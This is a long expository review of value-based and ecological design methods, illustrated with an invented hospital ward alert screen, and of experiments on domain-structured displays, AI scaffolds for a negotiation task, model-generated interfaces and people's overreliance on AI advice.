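Each line describes how to achieve the one above it and gives the reason for the one below it. The steps are not logical deductions. The hospital could also satisfy the norm by turning the screen round, and another hospital might decide that privacy requires hiding the colours too, since visitors know who is in which bed. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* therefore treats each step as an argument that stakeholders formulate for a particular context.

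*Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) adds a test for the upper step. The norms should be comprehensive enough that meeting them counts as adhering to the value. The bed-number norm fails this test if the vendor can sell patients' data. The proposal also restricts the lowest level to requirements on the system's inputs and outputs, so that an observer can check them without seeing inside the model. When a check fails, the observer can trace the failure upwards to the value at risk. This restriction would suit a hospital that buys a closed model, but it leaves out requirements on people, such as having someone available to answer a patient's complaint.

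The team must also decide who fills in the hierarchy. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* describes how participants applied it to a set of principles for using data in the city. Inviting every interest group would fit the principles of control and inclusion, but it takes a lot of work. A smaller group can do it if they record their reasoning, and one participant proposed keeping the record in an online document that others could add to. Outsiders could then see and criticise a decision, though they wouldn't have a vote. If two requirements conflict, the team can trace each to its value, but the hierarchy has no rule for choosing between them.

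### Value-based Engineering

Value-based Engineering has a stricter order of work and a rule for setting priorities. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, describe the method in detail, and Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, present it as standardised by the engineering association IEEE. Both took part in the working group for the standard. The method has roughly six steps:

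1. **Describe the context.** The team sketches how the system will operate, what data it moves, and which outside firms it relies on. It includes at least its direct suppliers in the ethical analysis, because a careless cloud provider can expose patients' records however careful the hospital is.
2. **Elicit values.** Representatives of direct and indirect stakeholders answer questions drawn from three ethical theories.
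3. **Cluster them.** A specialist, the "value lead", groups the answers under core values, such as privacy, and the more specific qualities that serve them, such as informed consent. The team then completes each cluster from law and philosophy, since people rarely think of everything that data protection law covers.
4. **Rank the clusters.** Executives and stakeholder representatives put them in order, and the executives openly endorse the result.
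5. **Write requirements.** Each quality becomes one or more requirements, if possible with a threshold that someone can test.
6. **Control the risks.** For each requirement, engineers ask what could prevent the system from meeting it, and add a control against each threat.

The team identifies many of the ethical issues through the questions in the second step. A utilitarian question covers the good and bad consequences of using the system on a large scale. A question from virtue ethics covers the system's long-term effect on people's character, and one from duty ethics covers principles that participants consider important enough to preserve in society. Where the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a fourth question. On the ward, participants would answer the first question by discussing the patients saved and those woken. The second might lead them to say that nurses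 could lose the habit of looking, or the confidence to call a doctor about a plain row. For the third, they might propose the principle that no patient should go without help because of a number.

In one case study, the method's developers worked with a telemedicine start-up that connected patients by video to a general practitioner, who referred them to highly rated specialists. The company's business plan listed 12 values, mostly familiar ones such as efficiency and convenience. Stakeholder representatives described 253 possible positive effects and 214 negative ones. Many overlapped, and the team reduced them to 14 core values. The utilitarian question produced the most ideas, but the virtue question produced the most original ones, including the worry that doctors who rated one another would become competitive and dishonest. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*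 (2022) likewise concludes that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on a technology, and recommends using several. The counts show that the questions prompt more ideas, but not that they lead to a better product.

The start-up also shows how a value can shape an interface. Its chief executive put equality first, meaning that poor and uninsured patients should have the same access to good specialists as everyone else. Equality also meant that doctors should not give worse care because of a patient's insurance, so the design left insurance status off the doctor's screen. Some requirements for equality had no technical solution, such as finding specialists who would accept these patients.

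The standard has seven criteria for ranking values. Stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm. The organisation should not use people merely as a means, its leaders should be able to accept responsibility for the priorities by their own principles, and the priorities should fit its stated ethics and business mission. It should also preserve the environment as far as possible and consider ethical guidelines. These criteria can exclude a bad priority, but they often leave several acceptable ones. The researchers advised the start-up to put shared medical knowledge first, while the chief executive preferred equality. Either ranking could have satisfied the criteria, but they would have led to different products.

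Spiekermann and Winkler also draw on the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values have a natural order, with lasting and intrinsic values above those that are useful for something else. In this order, respect between doctors outranks the efficiency of a database. Value sensitive design does not rank values, and its practitioners try to balance them. Under Scheler's ranking, a hospital could not give up patients' safety to save money. The ranking does not help set the alert threshold, because a missed alert can harm one patient and a false alert takes a nurse away from another who may need one.

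A requirement for the ward could be that a worried nurse or relative can get a clinician to the bedside within 30 minutes, whatever the colour of the row. One threat is that staff treat these requests as complaints, and a control would be to send the requests to an outreach nurse who does not manage the ward. Because a failure could kill a patient, the hospital would follow the method's high-risk path. This involves judging how much harm a failure would do, choosing controls strong enough for that harm, and recording the remaining risk. The chain from value to control gets a number in a "Value Register", where an auditor can later see who approved it. If the harms outweigh the benefits, the team should recommend not building the system.

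### Ready-made lists of values

*From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann, 2021) argues that companies are mistaken to begin with a published list of principles, as many do. The five principles that appear most often across 84 such lists are transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and privacy, and Spiekermann thinks they leave out much of what matters in a particular product. In 2017, Amazon's Alexa answered "I am so sad" by saying it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while the Russian assistant from Yandex replied that no one had said life was fun. The developers had in effect chosen between compassion and toughness, two values that are not on the usual lists.

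Spiekermann also thinks that lists direct attention to the wrong things. Two groups of students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking older customers' location in a fashion shop. The group that had read a list of values named privacy as the main ethical challenge. The other group had no list but visited the shop, and learned that customers mainly wanted help and cared less about privacy if they got it. This is weak evidence against lists, because the first group apparently did not talk to customers, so the visit alone could explain the difference.

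The list also returns later in Spiekermann's own method, when the team ranks its values and has to check them against laws and existing guidelines. That check would move privacy back above help. According to Friedman and colleagues, lists can orient a team quickly and persuade sceptical managers that values are a legitimate concern, but they can also make the listed values seem more important than others. It is probably best to talk to people first and then use a list to catch omissions. A team that began the ward screen with the five common principles would find privacy and accountability at once, but it might never think of patients' sleep or what a daughter knows about her father.

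### Ecological interface design

Ecological interface design begins with the work itself, whereas the methods so far begin with what people care about. It came from research on industrial plants and other complex systems in which people cannot directly see what matters for their goals. Vicente and Rasmussen criticise the usual displays in such places for giving each sensor its own indicator, so that operators have to combine the readings mentally to find out whether the plant is safe. The ward's risk score has nearly the opposite fault, because it combines the readings for the nurse, who then cannot work back from a score of 73 to the patient's condition.

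Designers start with a work domain analysis, which describes what the work is about and what limits it, whoever does it and whatever task they have in hand. They arrange the results in Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which runs from purpose to physical form. For a patient on the ward, a simplified version could be:

| Level | Patient on the ward |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Recovery and a safe return home |
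| Underlying laws and balances | Oxygen supply against the body's demand; fluid in against fluid out |
| General functions | Breathing, circulation, control of infection |
| Physical functions | What the lungs, heart, oxygen mask and drugs are doing |
| Physical form | Skin colour, position in bed, where the sensor is attached |

Moving down a level shows how something happens, and moving up shows why it matters. A loose sensor is a problem at the lowest level, while bleeding disturbs a balance near the top, and a nurse who can see both levels has a better chance of telling the two problems apart. The purpose at the top is also a value judgement. For a dying patient who has chosen comfort over treatment, the purpose is different, and falling blood pressure should not trigger an alarm.

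The method also uses Rasmussen's distinction between three ways of controlling an activity. Skill-based behaviour is fluent and needs little conscious thought, as when an experienced nurse notices that a patient is breathing too fast. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar sign triggers a known response, such as giving oxygen when the level falls below the patient's target. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how things work, which people need when no rule fits. For example, a bleeding patient usually has a fast pulse, but beta-blockers, which slow the heart, can prevent this. A nurse who relies on the usual rule could miss the bleeding.

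In *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen aim to support skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour without forcing people to think harder than the task requires. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) summarises how designers do this. They let people act directly on what they see, give each limit in the work a consistent visual cue, and show the important relationships on the screen. The paper cites studies in aviation, medicine and driving in which such interfaces reduced workload and improved performance.

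On the ward, the display could show each reading against a band marking that patient's normal range. For some people with chronic lung disease, the oxygen saturation band would run from 88 to 92%, so a reading of 90% would fall inside it. Drug doses would appear on the same timeline as pulse and blood pressure, so a nurse could see that a patient with a misleadingly normal pulse had taken a beta-blocker. The nurse could check only the colour when in a hurry, or look further down in the same program when a patient was puzzling.

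Simkute and colleagues apply the same idea to programming assistants, which could show a suggestion as an outline and as finished code at the same time. They also cite research in which explanations made without medical advice confused expert dermatologists by including irrelevant details, such as the texture of the surrounding skin. Adding explanation therefore does not always help, and domain experts have to decide what the interface shows.

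Designing for the work can differ from designing for the user's preferences. *Examining the Interface Design of Tidyverse* (Tanaka, 2025) finds elements of both in a popular set of data analysis tools. In one example, two older ways of drawing a chart silently drop records with missing values, while the newer tool either warns the analyst or plots the missing values as their own category. Few users would ask for a warning, but missing data limits what the chart can show. On the ward, the equivalent is to show a gap labelled "no blood test since yesterday", even though just displaying the score would look tidier.

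Ecological interface design has no procedure for consulting patients or for resolving their disagreements with staff. A work domain analysis of physiology will not show that visitors can read the screen.

### Constraint-driven context engineering

An AI system may not use clinical concepts even when the display is built on them. Suppose the hospital adds a language model that writes a one-sentence reason beside each red row. The sentence could be fluent but fail to reflect the patient's oxygen target. In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for building a field's rules and concepts into the information given to such a model. They call the result a "domain interface", but it lies between the AI and the field, and users may never see it.

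Designers first identify constraints, which can be technical, regulatory, institutional or normative. Normative constraints come from professional judgement and are often unwritten, so designers have to interview and observe practitioners. They also distinguish hard constraints, which the system must satisfy, from soft ones, which allow exceptions. Next, they determine what information each constraint requires, such as a guideline, a patient's record or a staff role. Finally, they choose a form for that information. One policy might become a document for people to read, a searchable index for the model and a set of rules for automatic checks.

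The form matters because a model can ignore what it reads. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish three uses of a constraint. Designers can give it to the model as guidance, enforce it through other software, or use it afterwards to verify the output. The ward's sentence might need all three. Designers could instruct the model to mention recent drugs that affect a reading, use software to limit the model to records the nurse may see, and add a separate check that would reject any sentence containing a measurement missing from the patient's record.

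Xu and colleagues tried the approach in three Australian projects. One helped clinicians plan care for people with chronic diseases, and required every item in a plan to show what supported it. An item based on a guideline had to link evidence about the patient to a medical rule, then to a decision, and then to the wording of the plan. The system detected a discrepancy in one patient's record, and a clinician confirmed it. The record showed a pending result from a government bowel-cancer test, but the patient was outside the age range for receiving the kit automatically.

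In another project, a model for predicting which local councils would get into financial trouble exposed inconsistencies in auditors' past assessments. The auditors realised that they had been combining two risks, a short-term lack of cash and long-term financial weakness, and rewrote their criteria. The healthcare project may have a similar problem, because it used care plans confirmed by clinicians as its standard of correctness, and experts' past decisions can contain mistakes and unexamined habits. The three cases show that teams can apply the method in different fields, but Xu and colleagues do not compare error rates with and without it.

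### The resulting screen

Together, the methods produce a more specific ward screen. Each feature in the table has a reason that staff or patients can dispute.

| On the screen | Value or clinical concept | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Red row with tone: "About 4 in 10 patients with this alert get worse" | Honesty about uncertainty | Calculate the figure from the hospital's own records and update it |
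| Amber row, silent: "About 1 in 7 get worse" | Safety, staff attention, patients' rest | A nurse looks at the patient within a fixed time |
| Plain row: "No alert" | Safety | Never display "safe", "stable" or a green tick |
| Readings against personal ranges, with drug times and gaps | Usual blood pressure, oxygen target, drug effects | Show any reading outside the patient's range and the age of each test |
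| "Page doctor" and "Do not page", in equal size | Professional judgement | Preselect neither |
| "Ask for a review", on the screen and at the bedside | Accountability, relatives' knowledge | A clinician comes within 30 minutes, whatever the colour |

The wording of the plain row reflects the number of patients the alerts miss. Of the 1,000 patients, 865 have neither a red nor an amber alert, and ten of those will still deteriorate. A green tick would wrongly imply to a nurse that all 865 were fine. "Page doctor" replaces "accept" because it names what will happen on the ward rather than just the nurse's attitude to the machine.

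The hospital could borrow ideas for the review button from *Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026), which is about robots that have to decide whom to help first. In Ng's example, a robot guide in a busy station leaves a tourist waiting while it helps a distressed person who has lost a wallet. The station has approved a short menu of priority rules, and authorised staff have chosen "urgent needs first" for the shift. The robot tells the tourist this rule. The tourist can challenge the delay and ask for a member of staff, but cannot change the rule.

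On the ward, the hospital would likewise approve the thresholds, post the current one where patients can read it, and let anyone contest a single result. A daughter who presses the button gets a clinician for her father without having to argue about false-alert rates. Ng has not tested the design and expects some people to find it harder to use than others. Nurses and relatives must be able to press the button for an unconscious patient. The hospital should also log the requests, because a series of justified requests about plain rows would be a reason to reconsider the threshold.

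### Conflict between stakeholders

All the methods leave some decisions to judgement, but they place those decisions at different points and give them to different people.

| Method | Left to judgement | When stakeholders conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Value sensitive design | Which indirect stakeholders to set aside; how many objections block an option | The team looks for a design that eases the tension, then removes strongly opposed options |
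| Values hierarchy | Whether a norm really captures the value | The team records the conflict and its reasons, without a rule for resolving it |
| Value-based Engineering | Which core values come first | Executives rank the values with stakeholders' support and endorse the result by name |
| Ecological interface design | What the work is for, and where its limits lie | No procedure |
| Constraint-driven context engineering | Which constraints are hard, and whose practice counts as correct | Hard constraints override soft ones; experts revise unclear criteria |

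For the threshold, value sensitive design is the most useful of the five for finding out who is worse off under each setting, and the most likely to produce the amber row. Value-based Engineering is better at holding someone accountable for the decision. Its weakness is that executives have the final say, and stakeholder representatives who depend on the organisation may find it hard to withhold their support. Spiekermann and Winkler say that executives should not impose a ranking by "brute force", but they do not say what happens if the representatives withhold support.

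The amber row does not remove the conflict either. If nurses must go to every amber patient at once, the hospital has in effect chosen the low threshold, with all 57 extra false alerts. If they may wait until the next routine round, some of the ten patients who would have benefited will deteriorate before a nurse sees them. The hospital still has to specify a response time in minutes in the requirement, and someone has to sign off on it.

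## Experiments on interfaces built around the structure of the work

The redesigned ward screen would show each reading against the patient's own range and put drug doses on the same timeline. Researchers have tested such displays in simulated industrial plants and hospitals since the 1990s, and have recently begun to build professional concepts into AI tools. These interfaces often help, but usually modestly and only on some tasks. The size of the benefit also depends on which interface they are compared with.

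### Ecological displays in control rooms

In industrial plants, the usual alternative to an ecological interface is a diagram of pipes and instruments. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* compared the two over six months on DURESS II, a simulation of a plant that heats and moves fluid. Participants started the plant up, tuned it, shut it down, and handled both routine and unfamiliar faults. According to Borst, Visser and colleagues, students in six-month studies of process control gained skill and knowledge from an ecological interface, but the studies had several limitations.

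Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested the idea with six licensed crews from a nuclear power station, in a realistic simulator of their own type of plant. Each crew used three sets of displays: computerised copies of the old wall panels, an improved version with small trend graphs, and ecological displays. Plant procedures covered three of the six scenarios. In the other three, operators had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong. An expert watched and awarded points for actions that other experts had specified in advance.

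Lau and colleagues expected the ecological displays to do best overall, especially in the unfamiliar scenarios. The displays had a marked advantage only while operators were monitoring for unanticipated events, before the first alarm sounded, and made no detectable difference to the other tasks. This pattern is plausible, because an alarm or a procedure already shows an operator where to look. But the ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results come from six turbine operators, too few to rule out smaller benefits on the other tasks.

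*Integrated System Design* lists favourable experiments from other fields, including neonatal intensive care, aviation and computer network management. In *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control*, experienced army officers performed significantly better with an ecological interface on six of seven measures. The benefit may not always last. In *Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness* (Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues, 2017), novice pilots flew a simulated aircraft better at first with an ecological display, but ended training at about the same level as a control group.

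### Ecological displays in hospitals

The medical evidence is more mixed. Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*, reviewed 16 studies in which clinicians tried new patient monitors. Clinicians noticed or responded to changes faster in 12 of the studies, and were more accurate or treated patients more efficiently in 10. Most of the new monitors simply turned numbers into shapes and colours. The review describes four experiments on displays that followed ecological design:

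| Experiment | Clinicians | Result with the ecological display |
|---|---|---|
| Effken, 1997 | 6 experienced nurses, 6 student nurses | Both groups began treatment sooner, used fewer drugs and kept readings in range for longer |
| Jungk, 1999 | 20 anaesthetists | They finished with readings in range more often, but worked much more slowly than with ordinary trend graphs |
| Jungk, 2000 | 16 anaesthetists | Three missed a case of blood loss that everyone in the control group identified |
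| Effken, 2008 | 32 intensive care nurses | They began treatment no sooner than with bar charts and reported a similar workload |

The 2008 display, which is the most similar to the ward screen, produced no clear benefit. Its designers studied nurses' work and arranged the screen in four levels, from the purpose (getting oxygen to the cells) down to the underlying physiology, much like the levels for the invented ward patient.

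The more favourable 1997 result has a weakness in its comparison. The researchers replaced some clinical terms with simpler ones, such as "resistance" for "systemic vascular resistance", so that students could follow. Their conventional display, a set of strip charts, also looked unlike a normal patient monitor. Both may have slowed the experienced nurses, which would help explain why students with the ecological displays matched them.

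Jungk's team then revised its design. Eye tracking showed that anaesthetists relied heavily on the new display but had little interest in some parts of it, such as temperature. The team removed those parts, moved the most useful information to better positions and tested the new version with eight other anaesthetists. All eight identified the blood loss, and did so faster than the first control group, although one missed a leaking breathing tube. There was no new control group, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The experiments suggest that domain semantics do not replace usability testing, since the first design was based on the structure of the work but made some anaesthetists miss a serious problem, which ordinary testing with users helped the team fix.

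Clinicians' preferences can also conflict with their performance. Görges and colleagues, whose work Andrade and colleagues describe, combined trends, alarms and drug information on a screen that staff could read from several metres away. Sixteen intensive care nurses used it to decide which of two patients needed attention first. They decided faster and more accurately than with conventional equipment, yet nine of them preferred the latter. A hospital that chose its screen by satisfaction scores could therefore pick the one with which nurses make slower and less accurate decisions.

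Redesigned displays may help partly by drawing attention to changes, whether or not they show what the changes mean. Tappan and colleagues added a triangle beside each reading on an otherwise normal monitor. The triangle grew as a change in the reading became more probable, but it did not show what the change meant. The 22 anaesthetists who tried it missed 11.2% of changes, compared with 18.8% on the unaltered monitor, and noticed changes 14 seconds sooner on average. An experiment that compares a rich ecological display with plain numbers cannot separate the benefit of drawing attention from the benefit of showing meaning.

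### Experts' own concepts

Another approach is to model the interface on how experts reason. Blike and colleagues interviewed heart anaesthetists about how they diagnose shock and find its cause, then built a display around the resulting decision model. Eleven anaesthetists made fewer diagnostic errors with it than with a table of numbers. But all of them had used the table first, so practice might account for the improvement.

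When Zhang and colleagues compared the same display with a commercial monitor, much of the advantage disappeared. Twelve anaesthetists detected the problem faster with the new display in only one of four scenarios. When the researchers paused the simulation to ask questions, participants knew the current readings better with the commercial monitor in three scenarios and understood the patient's condition better with the new display in one. Presenting information in experts' terms may therefore help them understand the whole situation but leave them knowing less about the details.

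Some AI tools apply experts' concepts to a model's output. A pathologist might search past cases by a clinical concept rather than by overall visual similarity, or a child-welfare screener might see a risk score broken down into features that screeners recognise. Unlike a patient monitor, which shows measurements, an explanation describes what a model did, and the model may not have used the expert's concepts. An explanation in familiar language could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing. A fair test of these tools would measure whether experts rely on them too much or too little, as well as whether they find the explanation clear.

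*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared explaining a model's reasoning with showing people the situation instead. The 180 participants played a spacecraft commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. Each studied six charts of a proposed flight path, made a decision, saw a computer's recommendation and then decided again. The recommendations followed a script that was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions.

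One group received no further help. Another first saw screens about navigation, weather and the angle of entry, and judged whether conditions were safe. A third received a one-sentence explanation with each recommendation, such as that the heating looked risky. The last group received both. Participants with no help made the right final decision about 70% of the time, and the other three groups about 80%. The screens and the explanations worked equally well, and combining them had no detectable added benefit.

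Srivastava and Feigh favour context because participants who saw it were better at identifying when the AI failed, and deferred to it slightly less than participants who saw only explanations. Both advantages are tentative:

- The AI failed in certain weather, and only the context screens described the weather.
- Participants who saw the context also learned the AI's assessment of the conditions, which was always correct.
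- The groups with no help and with context alone came from earlier experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign people across all four groups.
- For the difference in deference, the paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, but its own test statistic implies about 0.02. That test also compares all four groups at once, so it does not isolate context from explanations.

Even with help, participants still accepted roughly 40% of the wrong recommendations.

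### A scaffold for humanitarian negotiation

*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test with a modern chatbot of whether people do better when the interface displays the parts of a professional task. A chatbot can help with any part, but users have to know which parts exist and ask about them. The study examined scaffolds, which are visible structures that show these parts and guide work through them.

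The 800 participants prepared to negotiate for a fictional charity, Food Without Borders, which wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp. The militia commander who controlled access to the camp wanted the food distributed at once, under his guards' control, with rations for his own men. The charity insisted on choosing the recipients itself and giving nothing to the militia. Participants had 15 minutes to study 15 documents, some incomplete or contradictory, totaling about 7,000 words.

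Ma and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four interfaces:

- **Documents only:** the files and a notepad.
- **Chatbot:** the same, plus an assistant that had access to all the files.
- **Prefilled scaffold:** the chatbot, plus a completed AI analysis with links to its sources.
- **Step-by-step scaffold:** the chatbot, plus the same structure left empty. The system filled it in from the participant's conversation and pointed out one neglected area at a time. Participants could accept or reject later changes.

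The structure came from a field manual for humanitarian negotiators. It had sections for each side's stated positions and underlying interests, common ground and conflicts, possible deals, and red lines (limits that a side would not cross).

Participants then lost access to the files and had 17 minutes to answer ten questions, though they could still consult their notes, chats and scaffolds. Two experienced negotiators had listed what a good answer to each question would contain. For the charity's red lines, for example, the list included control over who received food and a ban on transfers to people linked to the militia. The main measure, coverage, was the average share of these items that a participant mentioned across nine questions. The negotiators considered the tenth question too open-ended to score.

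A language model scored the answers. The two negotiators had independently scored 100 participants, and their overall scores agreed closely. On a held-out sample, the model was reasonably accurate on individual items, but it matched the experts on every item in an answer only 46% of the time. Random scoring errors would mostly obscure real differences between the groups rather than create false ones.

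| Average result | Documents only | Chatbot | Prefilled scaffold | Step-by-step scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 26.5% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| Commander's red lines | 15.7% | 13.0% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| Main conflicts | 27.0% | 28.5% | 35.4% | 37.7% |
| Risks to the proposed deal | 34.5% | 33.9% | 33.7% | 36.9% |
| Feeling that the work was one's own (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

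On average, the three AI interfaces raised coverage by 3.7 percentage points over documents alone. The two scaffolds averaged 2.4 points more than the chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.6), which is about a sixth of a standard deviation (*g* = 0.16), or one or two more items out of 61. Ma and colleagues did not test each scaffold separately against the chatbot. The prefilled version was only one point ahead of it, so most of the combined gain came from the step-by-step version. The 3.2-point difference between the two scaffolds was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

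The result supports scaffolding, but the visible structure may not be the only cause. Both scaffolded interfaces also highlighted relevant passages in the files, which the plain chatbot did not. A different model wrote the scaffolds' contents. Most of the test questions also matched the scaffolds' sections, which participants could read as they wrote.

The scores are surprisingly low for people who had a completed analysis beside them. They mentioned less than a third of the items, and 44% ran out of time in at least one part of the test. The experiment did not score the AI's analysis on its own, so it does not show whether the participants improved on it. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note in *Addressing the Synergy Gap* that people with AI help usually do better than people alone, but seldom do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

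### How people worked with the scaffolds

The step-by-step scaffold changed what people asked the AI to do. Most users of the plain chatbot asked it to summarise or explain the documents, and on average 31% of a user's messages were pasted passages with no question. Ma and colleagues counted how many of four kinds of analysis each person requested: the charity's position, the commander's position, a comparison of the two, and a strategy or deal. Among people who used the assistant, the average was 2.4 with the step-by-step scaffold, 1.2 with the chatbot and 1.0 with the prefilled scaffold. People sent more messages with the step-by-step version, but they still requested more kinds of analysis when the researchers compared equal numbers of messages.

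People who requested more kinds of analysis also covered more items, scoring about 2.7 points higher for each additional kind. However, they chose what to request, so greater ability or motivation could explain both the variety of requests and the higher coverage.

People rated preparation as harder with the prefilled scaffold, which gave them a finished analysis, than with the step-by-step one (6.6 against 6.2 out of 7), probably because they had to read the analysis as well as the files. All three AI interfaces reduced people's sense that the preparation was their own work, and the scaffolds reduced it more than the chatbot. People felt equally in control with all four interfaces. A sense of ownership could matter to negotiators, who have to defend their positions in person, but the experiment did not include a negotiation.

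Participants rarely asked the AI to check or justify anything. Only 72 of 2,992 messages did so, and they came from 52 of the 481 people who used the assistant. Participants could also click a source link in the scaffold and read the original passage without sending a message, so it is unknown how often they checked the AI's claims against the files.

### What a scaffold leaves out

The scaffolds had no explicit section for risks to the proposed deal, and people who used them covered these risks no better than people without them. Ma and colleagues connect this to the "unprompted-item blind spot", a term from earlier research on decision aids for people's tendency to attend to what an aid lists and overlook relevant matters it omits.

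This experiment provides only weak evidence for the idea, though it is plausible. If the scaffolds had drawn attention away from risks, their users should have done worse on that question than people with the plain chatbot, but they did not. The chatbot, which had no scaffold, also did not improve coverage of risks over documents alone. Even on the eight topics the scaffolds did include, they produced no detectable gain over the chatbot on six. The results show that the scaffolds failed to help with risks, but not that leaving risks out caused harm. A better test would give half the participants the same scaffold with a section for risks.

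Ma and colleagues recommend treating a scaffold as a hypothesis about what the work requires and letting users revise it. Their example is DISCERN, a tool that lets managers edit the list of objectives behind a workplace decision. Revision depends on users noticing what is missing, which experts are more likely to do than beginners.

### Lay participants

Ma and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and did not seek out professional negotiators. In each group, 43% to 53% had no negotiation experience. Among people with documents only, each step up a four-level experience scale went with 2.6 more points of coverage. With AI help, experience made no detectable difference. Experienced participants also did not ask the plain chatbot for more kinds of analysis, so their negotiation experience apparently had not taught them what to ask an AI.

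The experiment cannot show whether professionals would benefit more or less from a scaffold. They might benefit less because they already know to identify the other side's red lines, or more because they can judge which parts of the analysis are wrong. The 15-minute exercise also gave people little time to learn an unfamiliar interface.

Many people also dropped out. Of those assigned to the chatbot, 55% finished and met the study's criteria, compared with 45% for each scaffold. The remaining participants were similar in age, education and experience across the groups. But if people who struggled with the scaffolds were more likely to leave, the results would overstate the scaffolds' benefit. Even a modest bias of this kind could account for a 2.4-point advantage.

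### Interfaces that models generate on demand

Building a scaffold for every profession takes experts and time. A model could instead generate a suitable interface for each request. Someone comparing flights might get a table with filters, and someone learning the piano might get a keyboard to practise on.

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works out what a request requires, plans the screens and controls, and writes the code. It then scores several versions against criteria it generates for that request and revises the best one, up to five times. The researchers recruited 428 people to compare the resulting interfaces with other responses, using 100 requests from ten fields.

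Raters preferred the generated interface to a text answer from Claude 3.7 in 84% of cases, and to one from GPT-4o in 69%. Its lead over GPT-4o was largest for appearance, at 80% to 13%, and much smaller for how efficiently a user could complete the task, at 54% to 41%. Raters chose the generated interface 94% of the time for data analysis, but only 50% of the time for advanced AI topics, where a written explanation may be enough.

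Raters judged each response on seven qualities, including clarity, ease of learning, satisfaction and "task efficiency", which was an opinion rather than a measured time. None of the ratings shows whether a user learned anything or reached a correct conclusion. Such preferences call for caution, given the nurses who preferred their old equipment even after doing better with new screens.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a stricter test, which a system passes only if it makes exactly the right change to a database. In a typical task, one AI agent looks up flights, and another generates a form to collect only the details that are still unclear. A simulated user fills in the form, and the first agent makes the booking. Across nine language models, this system's completion rate within three attempts was on average 4.5 percentage points higher than that of smolagents, a text-based system.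 The systems differed in other ways too, so the form may not account for the whole gain.

In a separate comparison, human reviewers judged that the generated forms reduced the number of exchanges needed from 3.4 to 1.2, and they found the delay acceptable in 85% of tasks. The researchers used only tasks in which the generated interface had already worked all three times, so these figures leave out the time people would lose on a broken form.

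Of the failures the researchers analysed, 52% involved unsuccessful interaction with the interface. One form let the user choose only a single option when the task required several. Another set the cabin class incorrectly, although the user had stated the right one, and offered no way to change it. Such forms can look good, and during training an AI judge that scored the forms' code and a text description of their controls sometimes gave high marks to forms that could not submit what the user wanted. The researchers revised the scoring to match what happened when the simulated user tried the forms, and added checks for accessibility.

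Generated interfaces also share a limitation of chat. Ma and colleagues point out that an interface built around a user's request may omit whatever the user did not know to ask for. A model could fill the gaps from a professional framework, but someone would still need to check that the framework suits the task.

These evaluations measure exchanges, delay and, in training, accessibility, as well as preference and task completion. Turchi and colleagues argue that evaluators should also consider whether people keep their autonomy and skills, and whether anyone can trace who contributed what to a decision. A test with a simulated user cannot measure most of these. For example, a generated form could list one airline's flights first, as reservation screens did in the 1980s, and the test would still count a success whenever the simulated user booked the flight it was told to book.

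## Experiments on keeping people from accepting wrong AI answers

People often accept wrong AI advice, as many did in the Mars-landing experiment even with extra help. The two main remedies in interface design are explanations, which give reasons for the AI's answer, and cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think before they accept it, such as committing to their own answer first. Both can reduce overreliance, but explanations seem to do so mainly when they are easy to check, and cognitive forcing has had mixed results outside simple tasks.

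Professional experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

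### Measuring reliance

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. People using screen A accept every answer. Screen B has a safeguard, and its users reject some right answers and some wrong ones. Assume that they correct every wrong answer they reject, and that every right answer they reject becomes an error.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 80 | 70 |
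| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Overreliance | 100% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 12.5% |
| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 82 |

The safeguard cuts overreliance by more than half, yet accuracy rises by only two points, because people fix 12 wrong answers and spoil ten right ones. In general, if the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, overreliance is *o*, underreliance is *u*, and people correct a share *c* of the wrong answers they reject, then:

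accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)*c*

Assuming that *c* is 1 is optimistic. If people on screen B corrected only half of the wrong answers they rejected, they would get 76 cases right, fewer than on screen A. The balance between catching wrong answers and rejecting right ones also shifts as models improve. If the AI were right in 95 cases out of 100, the same rates of reliance would give about 86 correct decisions, nine fewer than accepting every answer.

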